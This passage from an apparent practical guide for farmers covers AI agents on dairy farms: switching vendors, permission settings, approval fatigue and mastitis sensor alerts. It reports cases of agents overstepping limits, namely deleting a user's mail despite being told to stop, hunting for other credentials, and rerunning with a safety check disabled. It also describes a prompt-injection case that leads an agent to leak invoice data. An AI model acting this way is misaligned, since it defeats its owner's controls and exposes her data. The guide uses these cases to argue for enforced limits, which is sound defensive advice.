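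These rights cover raw and lightly processed data, such as the conductivity of a cow's milk, but generally not the results that a company's algorithms calculate from it, such as a mastitis risk score. A manufacturer can also refuse some requests in order to protect trade secrets or safety. Products from small companies are largely exempt, so a farmer may have fewer rights against a start-up than against Lely or DeLaval.

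A separate part of the Act covers switching between cloud services and should apply to most agents sold as online software. The customer can leave with at most two months' notice. The old provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days and keep the data available for at least another 30. From 12 January 2027, it can no longer charge for the switch, but it may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. The European Commission proposed loosening some of these rules in November 2025, so an operator should check the current text. Farmers outside the EU mostly have to get such terms into the contract. The Deere settlements concern repair and do not give farmers a general right to move their records to a competitor.

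Unlike a robot, an agent also collects the operator's instructions and corrections, such as never to buy on credit from a certain merchant. If these exist only in the agent's memory, she will have to teach them all again to the next one. She can avoid most of this work by keeping the instructions in her own document and pasting them into the agent from there.

### Internet failures, updates and damage

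An agent that runs on a model in a distant data centre stops when the farm's internet connection fails, but its last actions stay in place. If the agent had cut one group's ration for a single day, the operator needs to know whether the feeder will return to the normal ration or keep giving the smaller one. The simplest way to find out is to unplug the router for an afternoon while the vendor's representative is on the farm. The farm also needs a way to do the agent's work by hand. Repairs can depend on a connection too. The FTC order gives Deere until 31 December 2026 to enable owners to diagnose and reprogram machines offline, months after most of the other repair functions are due.

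Few farmers change the default settings, so an update that raises the threshold for a mastitis warning can change the farm's practice without anyone there deciding to. A new model can change how an agent handles every task at once. The operator should ask for advance notice of such changes in plain language and for the right to postpone them or return to the previous version for a few weeks. Vendors have good reason to refuse this for security fixes, which protect customers only if installed quickly. A fair compromise is to install security fixes automatically and give the operator a say over other updates, particularly any that give the agent new powers.

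Software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to what the customer paid in the previous year. If the example farm pays €150 a month for its agent, the limit is €1,800. Suppose the agent fails to enter a treated cow's number in the robot's software, and milk with antibiotic residues goes into the tank. Two days' milk from 65 cows giving 28 litres a day each is 3,640 litres, worth about €1,640 at 45 cents a litre, just under the limit. But if the dairy's lorry collects the milk and a full load of 25,000 litres has to be thrown away, the loss is €11,250, and the farm could have to pay the remaining €9,450 itself. A small customer will rarely persuade a vendor to raise the limit, but before signing she can ask her insurer whether the policy covers mistakes by software that acts on her behalf. The contract cannot relieve her of her own legal duties.

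### If the vendor fails or is sold

Companies that sell farm robots sometimes go out of business. Small Robot Company, a British start-up whose robots mapped and treated weeds, went into liquidation in 2024. The following year Taylor Farms, a large American producer of salads and vegetables, bought FarmWise, a Californian maker of weeding robots. A sale like this is usually better for customers than a closure, but it can leave a vegetable grower relying on a competitor for spare parts and software.

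When a vendor closes, farmers lose its services that day, but a machine they own may keep running until its first serious fault, unless it has to contact the company's servers to start or to renew a licence. An agent is usually a service, so the operator should assume that it could disappear within days and that the vendor may have no staff left to send her the data. Exporting a copy every month would limit the loss to a few weeks of data.

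The operator can also ask for a contract that lets her leave without a penalty if the company changes hands and promises several months' notice before the product is discontinued. A large discount for paying three years in advance is risky, because if the company goes bankrupt, she will have to claim her money alongside its other creditors. A large, established vendor is less likely to fail, but it can drop a product that sells badly, and one farm's objections will have little influence.

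### When the vendor also sells the feed

An agent that recommends or orders supplies may come from a company that sells them. A feed merchant, a chemical manufacturer or a lender could well offer one cheaply or free and earn the money back through sales. Nobody has measured how often this distorts an agent's advice on farms, but the incentive is clear, and the distortion could be too small for an operator to notice.

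On the example farm, suppose each cow gets 8 kg of concentrate a day, at €350 a tonne. An agent from the feed merchant raises this by 5%, or 400 grams a cow. Over a year the farm buys about 9.5 tonnes more, at a cost of €3,300. No single recommendation would look wrong, because a cow's appetite varies by more than 400 grams from day to day and extra milk will recover some of the cost. The agent might even be right, but to find out, the operator would need advice from somebody who earns nothing from the sale, such as an independent nutritionist.

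The same problem is harder to check for with chemicals, because a farmer who sprays and sees no disease cannot tell whether she needed to spray. With credit, the danger is what the vendor learns. A lender whose agent keeps a farm's accounts can see in March that the farm will be short of cash in May. It can then offer the farmer a loan before she thinks to ask another bank, knowing how badly she needs the money.

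Merchants have always given advice along with their products, and many farmers value it. A good sales representative knows that a customer who feels cheated will leave. A vendor's agent differs mainly in that it can act on its own advice many times a day. The operator can ask whether the vendor earns a commission on what the agent orders, whether the agent can recommend competitors' products, and who else in the company sees her accounts. She can also test the agent by entering a competitor's cheaper, equivalent feed and seeing whether the agent suggests it. It is safest to keep the adviser and the seller separate. For example, the feed merchant's agent could check stock levels while somebody else decides the ration.

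Free software from a machinery company raises a milder version of the question. According to The Robot Report, Deere will not charge for JD, a set of new features in its online Operations Center, which is open to farmers with any brand of machine. That is generous to small farms, but it also means Deere's cloud stores the records of farmers who own no Deere machines.

### Why vendors keep systems closed

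Vendors have real arguments for controlling their systems. A milking robot moves an arm under an animal, and a badly calibrated one can injure the animal or a person beside her. If an outside program has changed the settings, the manufacturer may be unable to tell whose mistake caused the injury. Every connection to other software also gives attackers another way in. In its statement on the settlement, quoted in Equipment World's *Deere Settles With FTC, 5 States to End Right-to-Repair Lawsuit*, Deere spoke of preserving its ability to support "equipment safety and innovation".

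For a person who works alone, integration may be the strongest argument for buying from a single vendor. The Swedish farmers complained that their various systems did not share information. A vendor that supplies the robot, the feeder and the agent can make them work together, and the operator has one number to call. With three vendors, each can blame the other two for a fault, which delays the repair. An operator who wants to protect her free time could reasonably accept some dependence in exchange.

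Safety and security justify controls on who can change what, but seldom a complete ban on outsiders. The FTC order combines access with such controls. Owners must log in, the software checks that they may see a particular machine's details, and Deere can require independent mechanics to have the owner's consent. A robot manufacturer could similarly let any agent read the milking data but allow only trained technicians to change the arm. Safety is a weak reason for a vendor to refuse other software even read access to the data.

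### What leaving would cost the example farm

The figures in this example are assumptions chosen to be plausible for a European farm, and readers should replace them with their own. The operator values her time at €25 an hour and pays €150 a month for her agent under a one-year contract. She wants to leave with five months remaining. She needs 30 hours to export the records, check them and set up a new agent. For the first four weeks, she also spends an extra 20 minutes a day checking the new agent's work.

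Replacing her five-year-old milking robot with another brand's is a much bigger step. A new robot costs €150,000, and she can sell the old one for €40,000. Altering the barn costs €20,000, and the switch takes 100 hours of her time. The herd gives 10% less milk for eight weeks, and she has to replace two cows that do not suit the new robot, at a net cost of €1,000 each.

| Cost | Changing the agent | Changing the robot |
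|---|---|---|
| New machine, less sale of the old one | none | €110,000 |
| Alterations to the barn | none | €20,000 |
| Remaining fees on the old contract | €750 | none |
| Operator's time | €980 | €2,500 |
| Lost milk | none | €4,600 |
| Replacing two cows | none | €2,000 |
| Total | €1,730 | €139,100 |

The table omits what she paid for the old robot, because that is a sunk cost. But the total somewhat overstates the cost of changing robots, since she would have had to replace the old one eventually. If a robot lasts 12 years, the old one had seven left, and after those seven years the new one will still have five. If those five years are worth five-twelfths of the new robot's price, or €62,500, the cost of changing falls to about €76,600, or nearly €11,000 for each of the seven years. A better robot would have to earn or save her that much a year, before interest, to justify the change.

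The agent costs less than the farmer's occasional irritation with it over two months might suggest. A one-month notice period would cut her remaining fees from €750 to €150. If her records do not export properly, she might have to retype ten entries per cow for each of the past two years. At a minute each, these 1,300 entries would take 22 hours and add about €540 to the cost of leaving. She would lose the daily milk yields because there would be too many to retype.

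These figures hold only if the agent and the robot are separate. If the robot's manufacturer supplies the agent and lets no other software read the milking data, she can replace the agent only by also replacing the robot or by accepting a much less useful agent. An operator choosing a robot should therefore ask which other companies' software can read its data, even if she doesn't plan to use an agent yet.

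## Deciding what the agent may do without asking

After choosing an agent, an operator has to decide what it may do without asking her. Answering questions about every action would take up her evenings, but if the agent never asks, she will learn of its mistakes only after they have cost her money or harmed her animals. Most farms will want something in between, which means deciding action by action.

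The evidence on deciding what an agent may do without asking comes mainly from software developers, who have used agents the longest, and from online experiments in which volunteers approved or refused an agent's requests. It shows fairly well how people respond to repeated requests for permission. It is a weaker guide to how much a farmer should delegate, because a farmer cannot undo feeding a cow the way a developer can usually restore yesterday's version of a file.

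### Four questions and four settings

The operator starts by listing the actions the agent could take, in narrow terms. "Buying feed" is too broad, because reordering the usual concentrate is much less risky than buying hay from a stranger. She then answers four questions about each action:

- Can she undo it?
- How soon would harm follow?
- Could she tell a good result from a bad one?
- What is the largest loss it could plausibly cause, if the agent repeated the mistake until she noticed?

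The answers lead to one of four settings. Under *never*, the agent cannot take the action. Under *ask first*, it must wait for her approval. Under *act and report*, it acts and lists the action in a report she reads the same day. Under *act freely*, it acts and records the action only in its log of what it decided and did, which she looks through now and then.

She also needs to choose two amounts of money: a loss she would shrug off and a loss the farm could not easily bear. On the example farm these are €100 and €5,000, and serious harm to a person or an animal counts as more than €5,000. She then applies these rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

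1. Never, if the largest loss is over €5,000 and she cannot undo the action, or if it is over €100 and she could not tell a good result from a bad one.
2. Act freely, if the largest loss is under €100.
3. Act and report, if she would read the report in time to undo the action before it did much harm.
4. Ask first, for everything else.

Forbidding an action the operator can't judge makes more sense than having the agent ask her, because her approval adds nothing if she would say yes to good and bad proposals alike. If her accountant can judge the action, the agent can ask the accountant instead.

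Software agents already use a similar order. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes systems that block forbidden actions, allow low-risk ones and send the rest to a person. These systems sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. A farmer also has to consider speed, because she is often away from the screen, and whether she knows enough to judge the result.

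The losses in this table are assumptions for the example farm.

| Action | Can she undo it? | How soon harm follows | Can she judge it? | Largest loss | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Animals** | | | | | |
| Put a cow on the list for checking | Yes | Hardly any harm | Yes | €10 | Act freely |
| Turn up the barn fans in hot weather | Yes | Hours | Yes | €30 | Act freely |
| Change the herd's ration by up to 5% | Yes, from the next feed | Days | Yes, from milk yields | €200 | Act and report |
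| Call out the vet | No | At once | Yes | €150 | Ask first |
| Sell a heifer | No | At once | Yes | €1,500 | Ask first |
| Clear a treated cow's milk for the tank | No | Hours | Yes, from her treatment record | €11,250 | Never |
| **Money** | | | | | |
| File an invoice in the accounts | Yes | Weeks | Yes | €50 | Act freely |
| Pay an invoice that matches a delivery note | Seldom | Same day | Yes | €3,000 | Ask first |
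| Fix next year's milk price with a futures contract | No | Months | No | €10,000 | Never |
| **Supplies** | | | | | |
| Reorder the usual concentrate | Yes, before delivery | Days | Yes | €300 | Act and report |
| Buy hay from a new supplier, no returns | No | On delivery | Yes | €1,500 | Ask first |

The €200 for the ration is based on each cow giving one litre less a day for a week before the operator notices. The €11,250 is the price of a lorry-load of milk spoiled by antibiotic residues.

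Judging actions one at a time can miss the harm they do together. If the agent may raise a ration by 5% and does so ten times, the ration ends up 63% higher. The limit should therefore count from the ration the operator set, not from yesterday's. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an office example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's rule.

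### Why a hard limit is stronger than an instruction

A hard limit is a restriction enforced by something outside the agent, such as the bank or the feeding machine, and the agent cannot override it. An instruction such as "never spend more than €500" is text that the AI model reads along with emails, invoices and other material. The agent will usually follow it, but the model can misread it or lose track of it during a long task, and someone can hide a conflicting instruction in an email.

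Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who had told her agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Agents can also work around an obstacle while trying to be helpful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that got a login error and searched the computer for other credentials, and another that failed a safety check and tried again with the check switched off. On a farm, if an order fails because the agent's bank card has reached its limit, the agent might find the number of the farm's other card in an old email and use that. A hard limit therefore works only if it covers every way the agent could get the same result.

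In the crop-growing agent that Kaushik and colleagues tested in a simulator, one AI model proposed an amount of water or fertiliser, another reviewed it, and a simple fixed program then checked that the amount was within set bounds. On the example farm, the operator could set a maximum ration in the feeder itself and give the agent a login that lets it read the milking robot's data but not change its settings.

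A "never" button in a vendor's app may not block everything it should. Yan built a program in which an AI model sorted an agent's tools into categories, such as spending and deleting, so that the user's rules could apply to them. In a simulation, the program failed to block 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. The operator should ask what enforces the rule and then test it, for example by telling the agent to place a small order that should be declined on its card.

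Refusing a single request limits the agent even less. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that agents distinguish a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. If a farmer turns down hay from one dealer, the agent may come back with hay from another. Telling it "No hay before June" would prevent the second request.

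Hard limits are crude, though. A €500 limit will let through a €300 order for the wrong feed and block a €600 pump that the farm needs tonight. But it does cap the largest loss, and that can be enough to move an action from "ask first" to "act and report".

### Why approvals wear out

Requiring approval only works if the operator reads the requests, and people who get many requests tend to stop reading them. The most detailed data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work, so they were willing to object when they had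 something substantial to review.

To test whether people read the requests they approve, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a separate AI model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the product with the check. The testers were also not risking their own work, so a farmer spending her own money would probably do better. At forty purchases a month, she would see only one or two requests a day, so the 17% figure is the fairer comparison.

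Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed approvals or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals off. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. So some of them are watching the agent instead of approving its actions, which a farmer in the milking parlour or on a tractor can't do.

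Fatigue is only part of the problem. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The session took about 11 minutes. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Another group first set their own rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came back to them, and felt just as much in control as the other participants. The experiment can't explain why they approved more, but it shows that an "ask" rule is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

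The information in an approval request makes a large difference to whether people catch unsafe actions. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, but 24% when the screen also showed the user's original instruction, the exact details and history of the action, and a one-sentence summary of its combined effect. Most of the improvement came from the added information, and the benefit of arranging it well was less certain. The better screen raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds. For a feed order, a good request would show the product, price and supplier, what the farm ordered last time, and anything that has changed.

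*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that human review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent approve everything automatically, and in 31 the request was too obscure to judge. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the maker of another programming agent, also argue in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that asking too often is itself a safety problem. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests pile up. More dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every request than when she was sent about two-thirds of them. This result follows from the assumption that she tires, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure it.

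Automated checks are replacing human approval in ordinary products too. In late October 2026, Anthropic began making them the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so a farmer who expects her agent to ask first should look at the setting. Anthropic tested the check on computer commands, so it may not recognise a dangerous feed ration. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped, the check missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

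### When an approval is worth the time

Suppose the agent on the example farm makes 40 purchases a month and gets 1% of them wrong, at a loss of €300 per error. Without approvals, the expected loss is 40 × 0.01 × €300, or €120 a month. If the operator spends two minutes on each approval and values her time at €25 an hour, the approvals take 80 minutes a month and cost about €33. To break even, she has to catch about 28% of the errors, which would save €33 of the €120.

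If she caught only 13.6% of the wrong requests, like Anthropic's testers, she would save €16 but end up €17 worse off overall. If she caught 76%, like the volunteers with the best screen, she would save €91 and end up €58 better off. Her own rate is probably somewhere in between. She knows feed far better than the testers knew their commands, but the volunteers stayed alert because half of their requests were unsafe, while only one in a hundred of hers would be wrong.

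She can get a better result by requiring her approval only for risky purchases. Suppose ten of the 40 purchases involve a new product or supplier and account for three-quarters of the errors.

| Purchases | Cost of approvals | Most they could save | Share of errors she must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | €33 | €120 | 28% |
| The 10 with a new product or supplier | €8 | €90 | 9% |
| The 30 routine ones | €25 | €30 | 83% |

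Approving the ten is almost certainly worth her time, but not the other 30. A daily report would let her catch some of the routine errors before delivery with much less effort. She could also approve a week's orders as a single plan, since developers looked more closely at plans than at single requests. Nobody has tested whether farmers would do the same.

She would see only about five real mistakes a year, so it would take her a long time to learn what share she catches. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the person notices them. A family member could occasionally slip in an order for the wrong feed, as long as somebody cancels it if she misses it.

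### Judging an agent by its worst work

The sum depends on the 1% error rate, and an operator who has watched a good demonstration will probably underestimate it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question several times.

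On a single try, the five most reliable models were right 96% to 98% of the time. They also got at least one answer right in every group, so a salesman could have made any of them look perfect by choosing which example to show. The researchers counted a group as passed only if the model got all 16 answers right, on four tries at each of four variants. By that standard, the five models passed 86% of the groups on average, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29 points behind when every answer had to be right.

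An agent that repeats a task all month must meet a stricter standard. At an error rate of 1%, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one of 40 purchases will be wrong. At 3%, the chance is 70%. Feeding 64 cows correctly doesn't make up for killing one by giving her ten times her ration. When deciding what to delegate, the operator should therefore consider how much harm the agent could plausibly do on its worst day.

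The percentages don't apply directly to farms, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, and the models answered in a single reply without tools. Even individual volunteers got only 91% of the original questions right. The kinds of mistake are more useful to a farmer. Misread pictures caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text. The models repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden or overlapping objects, and cows in a barn overlap most of the time. An agent that matches invoices reliably may still miscount the herd on camera, whereas the farmer can count it well herself. Checking the agent's work with a second AI model may not help much, because different models often failed on the same variant.

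A system can also leave a farm worse off than having none. In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of controller to fertilise and water simulated crops. When they varied the crop, one conventional type earned less on average than doing nothing. A vendor's comparison with a careless farmer would not reveal this, so the operator should ask how the agent compares with doing nothing.

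### When asking first does the harm

The sum leaves out the harm that waiting for permission can do. A programming agent can stop safely when nobody answers. For example, Anthropic's automated check ends an unattended task after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, and the files stay as they were. But conditions in a barn can get worse while the agent waits. If the fans are too low on a hot night and the agent waits until six in the morning for permission to turn them up, the cows will suffer for hours.

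The sorting procedure covers that case by letting the agent turn up the fans without asking, since this costs at most €30. Turning them off is a separate action and needs a different setting. A thermostat that starts the fans at a fixed temperature would be even better, because it needs neither an agent nor an internet connection.

Calling the vet is harder. Suppose the barn camera shows a cow that has been in labour for hours without progress, and the operator is asleep. A visit costs €150, while losing the cow and calf would cost €2,000. Even if only one call in ten is necessary, ten visits cost €1,500 and prevent a loss of €2,000, provided the vet arrives in time. The agent should ring the operator first and call the vet if she hasn't answered within, say, 20 minutes. (She should agree this with the vet, who may not enjoy the other nine visits.)

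A lost sale usually does less damage. If a dealer's offer for a heifer expires while the operator is out of signal, she may get €100 less for the animal next week. The agent should keep waiting for her reply in this case, because if it sold the wrong heifer, she would lose one she meant to keep for years.

Every action set to "ask first" therefore needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. The operator can choose the rule by comparing the harm a wrong action could do with the harm of waiting. For actions the operator can undo, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels. This would suit a feed order that goes out at six in the evening but not a payment, because the operator may not have answered only because her phone is in the tractor.

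Careful approval also blocks some good actions. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the ordinary prompt refused 8% of the legitimate requests, and those with the most informative screen refused 14%. The difference may be due to chance, but wrongly refusing an order for milk powder could leave the calves without enough milk. If the operator refuses requests because she is too busy to read them, the agent is asking too often or at the wrong time of day.

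## Setting alerts that will be answered

Operators have to divide their attention between approval requests and alerts from sensors, machines and the agent itself. An alert helps a sick cow only if somebody goes to look at her, but farmers leave many alerts unanswered, often with good reason. Most alerts can be false even when the sensor works fairly well.

Nearly all the evidence comes from dairy sensors, mainly those that detect mastitis. It applies directly to an agent that reads the same sensors, because the agent receives the same imperfect alerts. How farmers respond to an agent's alerts about invoices or orders is still unknown, but the arithmetic of false alerts is the same for any rare problem.

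### Why most alerts can be false

Two percentages describe how well a sensor separates sick cows from healthy ones. Sensitivity is the share of sick cows that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of healthy cows that don't. Improving one usually worsens the other. If the vendor raises the reading that triggers an alert, the sensor flags fewer healthy cows but also fewer sick ones.

The operator sees a list of cows, not these two percentages, and wants to know how many of the cows are really sick. Hogeveen, Kamphuis and colleagues (2010) explain in *Sensors and Clinical Mastitis* that this share depends on how common the disease is as well as on the sensor. When a herd has two sick cows and sixty healthy ones, a small error rate among the healthy cows is enough to make most of the alerts false.

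A field test on 114 Bavarian farms with milking robots shows how large this effect is (Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022, *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis*). Technicians checked the udder and first milk of every lactating cow for clinical mastitis, the kind that makes the milk visibly abnormal, and the researchers compared the findings with the robot's latest data.

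The data from DeLaval's robots covered 1,831 cows, 70 of which had clinical mastitis. At the lower of two warning levels, the robots flagged 43 of the 70 sick cows (61.4% sensitivity), but also about 188 of the 1,761 healthy ones (89.3% specificity). Fewer than one in five flagged cows therefore had clinical mastitis.

With the same rate of disease, the example farm would have 2.5 sick cows among its 65 on an average day. The robot would flag 1.5 of these (61.4%) and 6.7 of the 62.5 healthy cows (10.7%). The operator's list would contain about eight cows, one or two of them sick, and another sick cow would be missing from it. If she needs five minutes to find, fetch and examine each cow, she spends 40 minutes on the list, more than 30 of them on healthy animals.

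| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cows flagged | Sick cows flagged | Sick cows missed | Share of true alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower warning level | 61.4% | 89.3% | 8.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 19% |
| Higher warning level | 31.4% | 97.2% | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 31% |
| Standard proposed for severe mastitis | 95% | 99% | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 79% |

Dairy researchers have proposed the standard in the last row for severe mastitis, which makes the whole cow ill. It looks excellent here only because the table applies it to all clinical mastitis. Suppose the farm's 65 cows get mastitis at a rate of 30 cases per 100 cows a year, and one case in ten is severe. The farm would then have about two severe cases a year. Testing every cow twice a day takes 47,450 tests a year, and at 99% specificity about 475 of them would give a false alert. Fewer than one alert in 200 would point to a severe case.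 Some of the others would lead the operator to a milder infection, so those checks would still be useful, but she could not treat each alert as an emergency.

False alerts cost even more if the robot acts on them. If it discarded the milk of the 6.7 healthy cows on the list, at 28 litres a cow and 45 cents a litre, the farm would lose about €84 a day, or nearly €31,000 a year.

The 61.4% comes from only 70 sick cows, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 49% and 73%. On their most sensitive lists, the other three brands had sensitivities of 68% to 78% and specificities of 79% to 92%. None came near the 99% specificity that an international standard for milking robots recommends. Bausewein, whose dissertation includes the field test, warns against using the test to compare brands, since manufacturers suggested the farms and the farmers volunteered.

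Many of the false alerts also have a cause. Cows with high cell counts in two consecutive monthly milk tests were much more likely to trigger one. These cows may have subclinical mastitis, an inflammation without visible signs, so the sensor may be detecting a real change.

Vendors' figures can also be hard to interpret because studies test sensors in different ways. Sani, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Application of precision livestock farming*, reviewed 151 sensor systems for dairy cows, 52 of them for mastitis. Sensitivity in the mastitis studies ranged from 26% to 98% and specificity from 40% to 99.8%. Part of this spread probably comes from how researchers count correct alerts. An alert may count as correct if the cow falls ill within a certain number of days. Hogeveen and colleagues found studies that allowed anything from 0 to 17 days, and sensors looked better when the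 period was longer. Many studies also used a single herd, often on a research farm. A buyer should ask how many ordinary farms the vendor tested, what counted as a sick cow, and how much time could pass between the alert and the illness.

### A true alert can look false at first

Even a correct alert can damage a farmer's trust if it comes too early. *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System* (Pries, Nankemann and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial system from the Austrian company smaXtec. A sensor in a cow's stomach measures her temperature and movement, and AI software looks for departures from her normal pattern. On nine German farms, staff examined the cow after each of 102 mastitis alerts, and the researchers asked about her again four days later.

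Forty of the alerts, or 39%, turned out to be true. But only 21 of those cows had visible mastitis on the first day, and the other 19 developed it within the next four. A farmer who looked once would have dismissed 81 alerts as false and been wrong about 19 of them. A farmer who finds nothing should therefore look again if the readings stay abnormal over the next four days, and an agent can keep the list of cows to recheck.

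The 39% could be too low, because farmers treated many of the cows that never became visibly ill, and the treatment may have prevented some cases. About half of these 62 cows got only anti-inflammatory painkillers, and seven got antibiotics. Some of them probably needed neither. Penn State Extension's *Precision Livestock Farming* (2023) describes sensors as screening tools that cannot replace a health examination. An alert that reads "check cow 41's left rear quarter" is therefore better than "cow 41 has mastitis", which encourages the operator to treat the cow before examining her.

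The share of true alerts ranged from 0% to 100% across the nine farms. Some farms had as few as three alerts, so much of the difference may be luck, but a vendor's average is still a poor guide to one particular barn. The operator can keep her own tally on a sheet by the robot, with columns for true alerts, false alerts and sick cows that triggered no alert. She will need many alerts before the tally gives a precise estimate. If 12 of her first 30 alerts are true, the long-run share could still be anywhere from about 25% to 58%.

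### What farmers do with alerts

*On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology* (Eckelkamp and Bewley, 2020) followed 1,171 cows on four commercial dairy farms in Kentucky from October 2015 to October 2016. Each cow wore a leg tag that measured her steps and lying time and a collar that measured her eating time. A cow went on the day's alert list if any of these fell at least 30% below her own average for the previous ten days. The farmers then recorded whether they believed the alert and whether they had looked at the cow.

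The system produced 24,012 alerts in the year, about 16 per farm per day. Farmers believed 55% of them, doubted 8%, and apparently did not respond to the remaining 37%. They looked at the cow for 21% of all alerts, though one farm did so for 2% and another for 45%. As the year went on, farmers became more likely to ignore alerts completely.

Alarm fatigue means that people respond less to alerts when there are too many or they are often false. Farmers on the Kentucky farms believed about a third of all alerts and still did not go to the cow, so distrust is only part of the problem. Perhaps they already knew why she had eaten less, or could think of nothing useful to do about it. Eckelkamp and Bewley concluded that farmers will use such alerts only if they can act on each one.

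Farmers were more likely to believe an alert and check the cow on days with 20 or fewer alerts, when she had calved recently, and during the working week. They also responded more to changes in eating or activity, or in several behaviours at once, than to changes in lying time. Changes in lying time alone triggered 9,777 alerts, 41% of the total. A farm that switched these off would have far fewer alerts and might lose few that anyone acted on.

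The limit of 20 is a weak guide for a small farm. The four herds averaged nearly 300 cows, and the study didn't randomly assign farmers short or long lists. A change of feed can set off dozens of alerts in one day, and a farmer who knows the cause has no reason to check every cow. The number of checks may be a more useful guide. At 21% of 16 alerts, farmers checked three or four cows a day. The study also recorded what farmers believed, with no independent examination to show which cows were ill.

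Bavarian farmers are selective about which alerts they check, too. Bausewein and colleagues surveyed 47 milking robot owners and found that 42% went to look at a newly flagged cow only after four or more warnings in a row. If a cow is milked two or three times a day and every milking produces a warning, the fourth comes 24 to 36 hours after the first. The paper gives two figures, 44% and 48%, for the share of farmers who thought the robot flagged too many healthy cows. It also gives two figures for the share who usually checked within 12 hours, but these, 23% and 53%, are too far apart to rely on.

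Waiting for a repeat alert makes some sense because it reduces false alerts. If errors at successive milkings were independent, a healthy cow would trigger two false alerts in a row only 1.1% of the time, compared with 10.7% for one. But a sick cow would trigger two in a row only 38% of the time, compared with 61% for one. In practice, the same cows with high cell counts keep setting off the alert, so waiting removes fewer false alerts than it would if errors were independent, and it always delays the response.

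Farmers also learn to ignore particular cows. In the survey, 57% said they no longer checked "chronic" cows, which repeatedly trigger alerts without visible signs of mastitis. This saves many unnecessary walks, but a chronic cow can still develop acute mastitis, and that alert will look the same as her earlier ones.

When Dutch researchers followed seven farms for three weeks, farmers checked only about 3% of the mastitis alerts. They chose well, since two-thirds of the cows they checked had clinical mastitis, but they still missed 74% of the cases the alerts had flagged. The study was small, but it may be the clearest sign that a farmer's judgement cannot make up for far too many alerts.

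Farmers may not notice the cases their alerts miss. In Bavaria, 68% were very satisfied with how their robot detected mastitis, although nearly half complained about false alerts. A farmer discovers a false alert as soon as she looks at the cow, but she may never learn that the robot missed a mild case that cleared up by itself.

Mollenhorst, Rijkaart and Hogeveen (2012), in *Mastitis alert preferences of farmers milking with automatic milking systems*, used conjoint analysis to study what farmers want from alerts. In this method, people weigh up imagined products so that researchers can work out which features matter most to them. Farmers wanted few false alerts, more emphasis on severe cases, and good timing. *A Literature Review of Modeling Approaches* gives the desired timing as no more than 24 hours before the disease appears. A warning four days ahead sends the farmer to a cow that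 still looks well.

### A daily budget for alerts

A less sensitive setting can find more sick cows if the operator answers all its alerts. On the example farm, the lower warning level flags 1.5 sick cows. If the operator checks 21% of the list, as in Kentucky, and picks at random, she finds 0.3 sick cows on average. The higher level flags 0.8 sick cows, but the list has two or three names and she can check them all. She would have to check at least half of the longer list to find as many. A farmer who knows her herd picks better than at random, so she may not need to check as much of it. But few of the farmers in these studies checked anywhere near half of their alerts.

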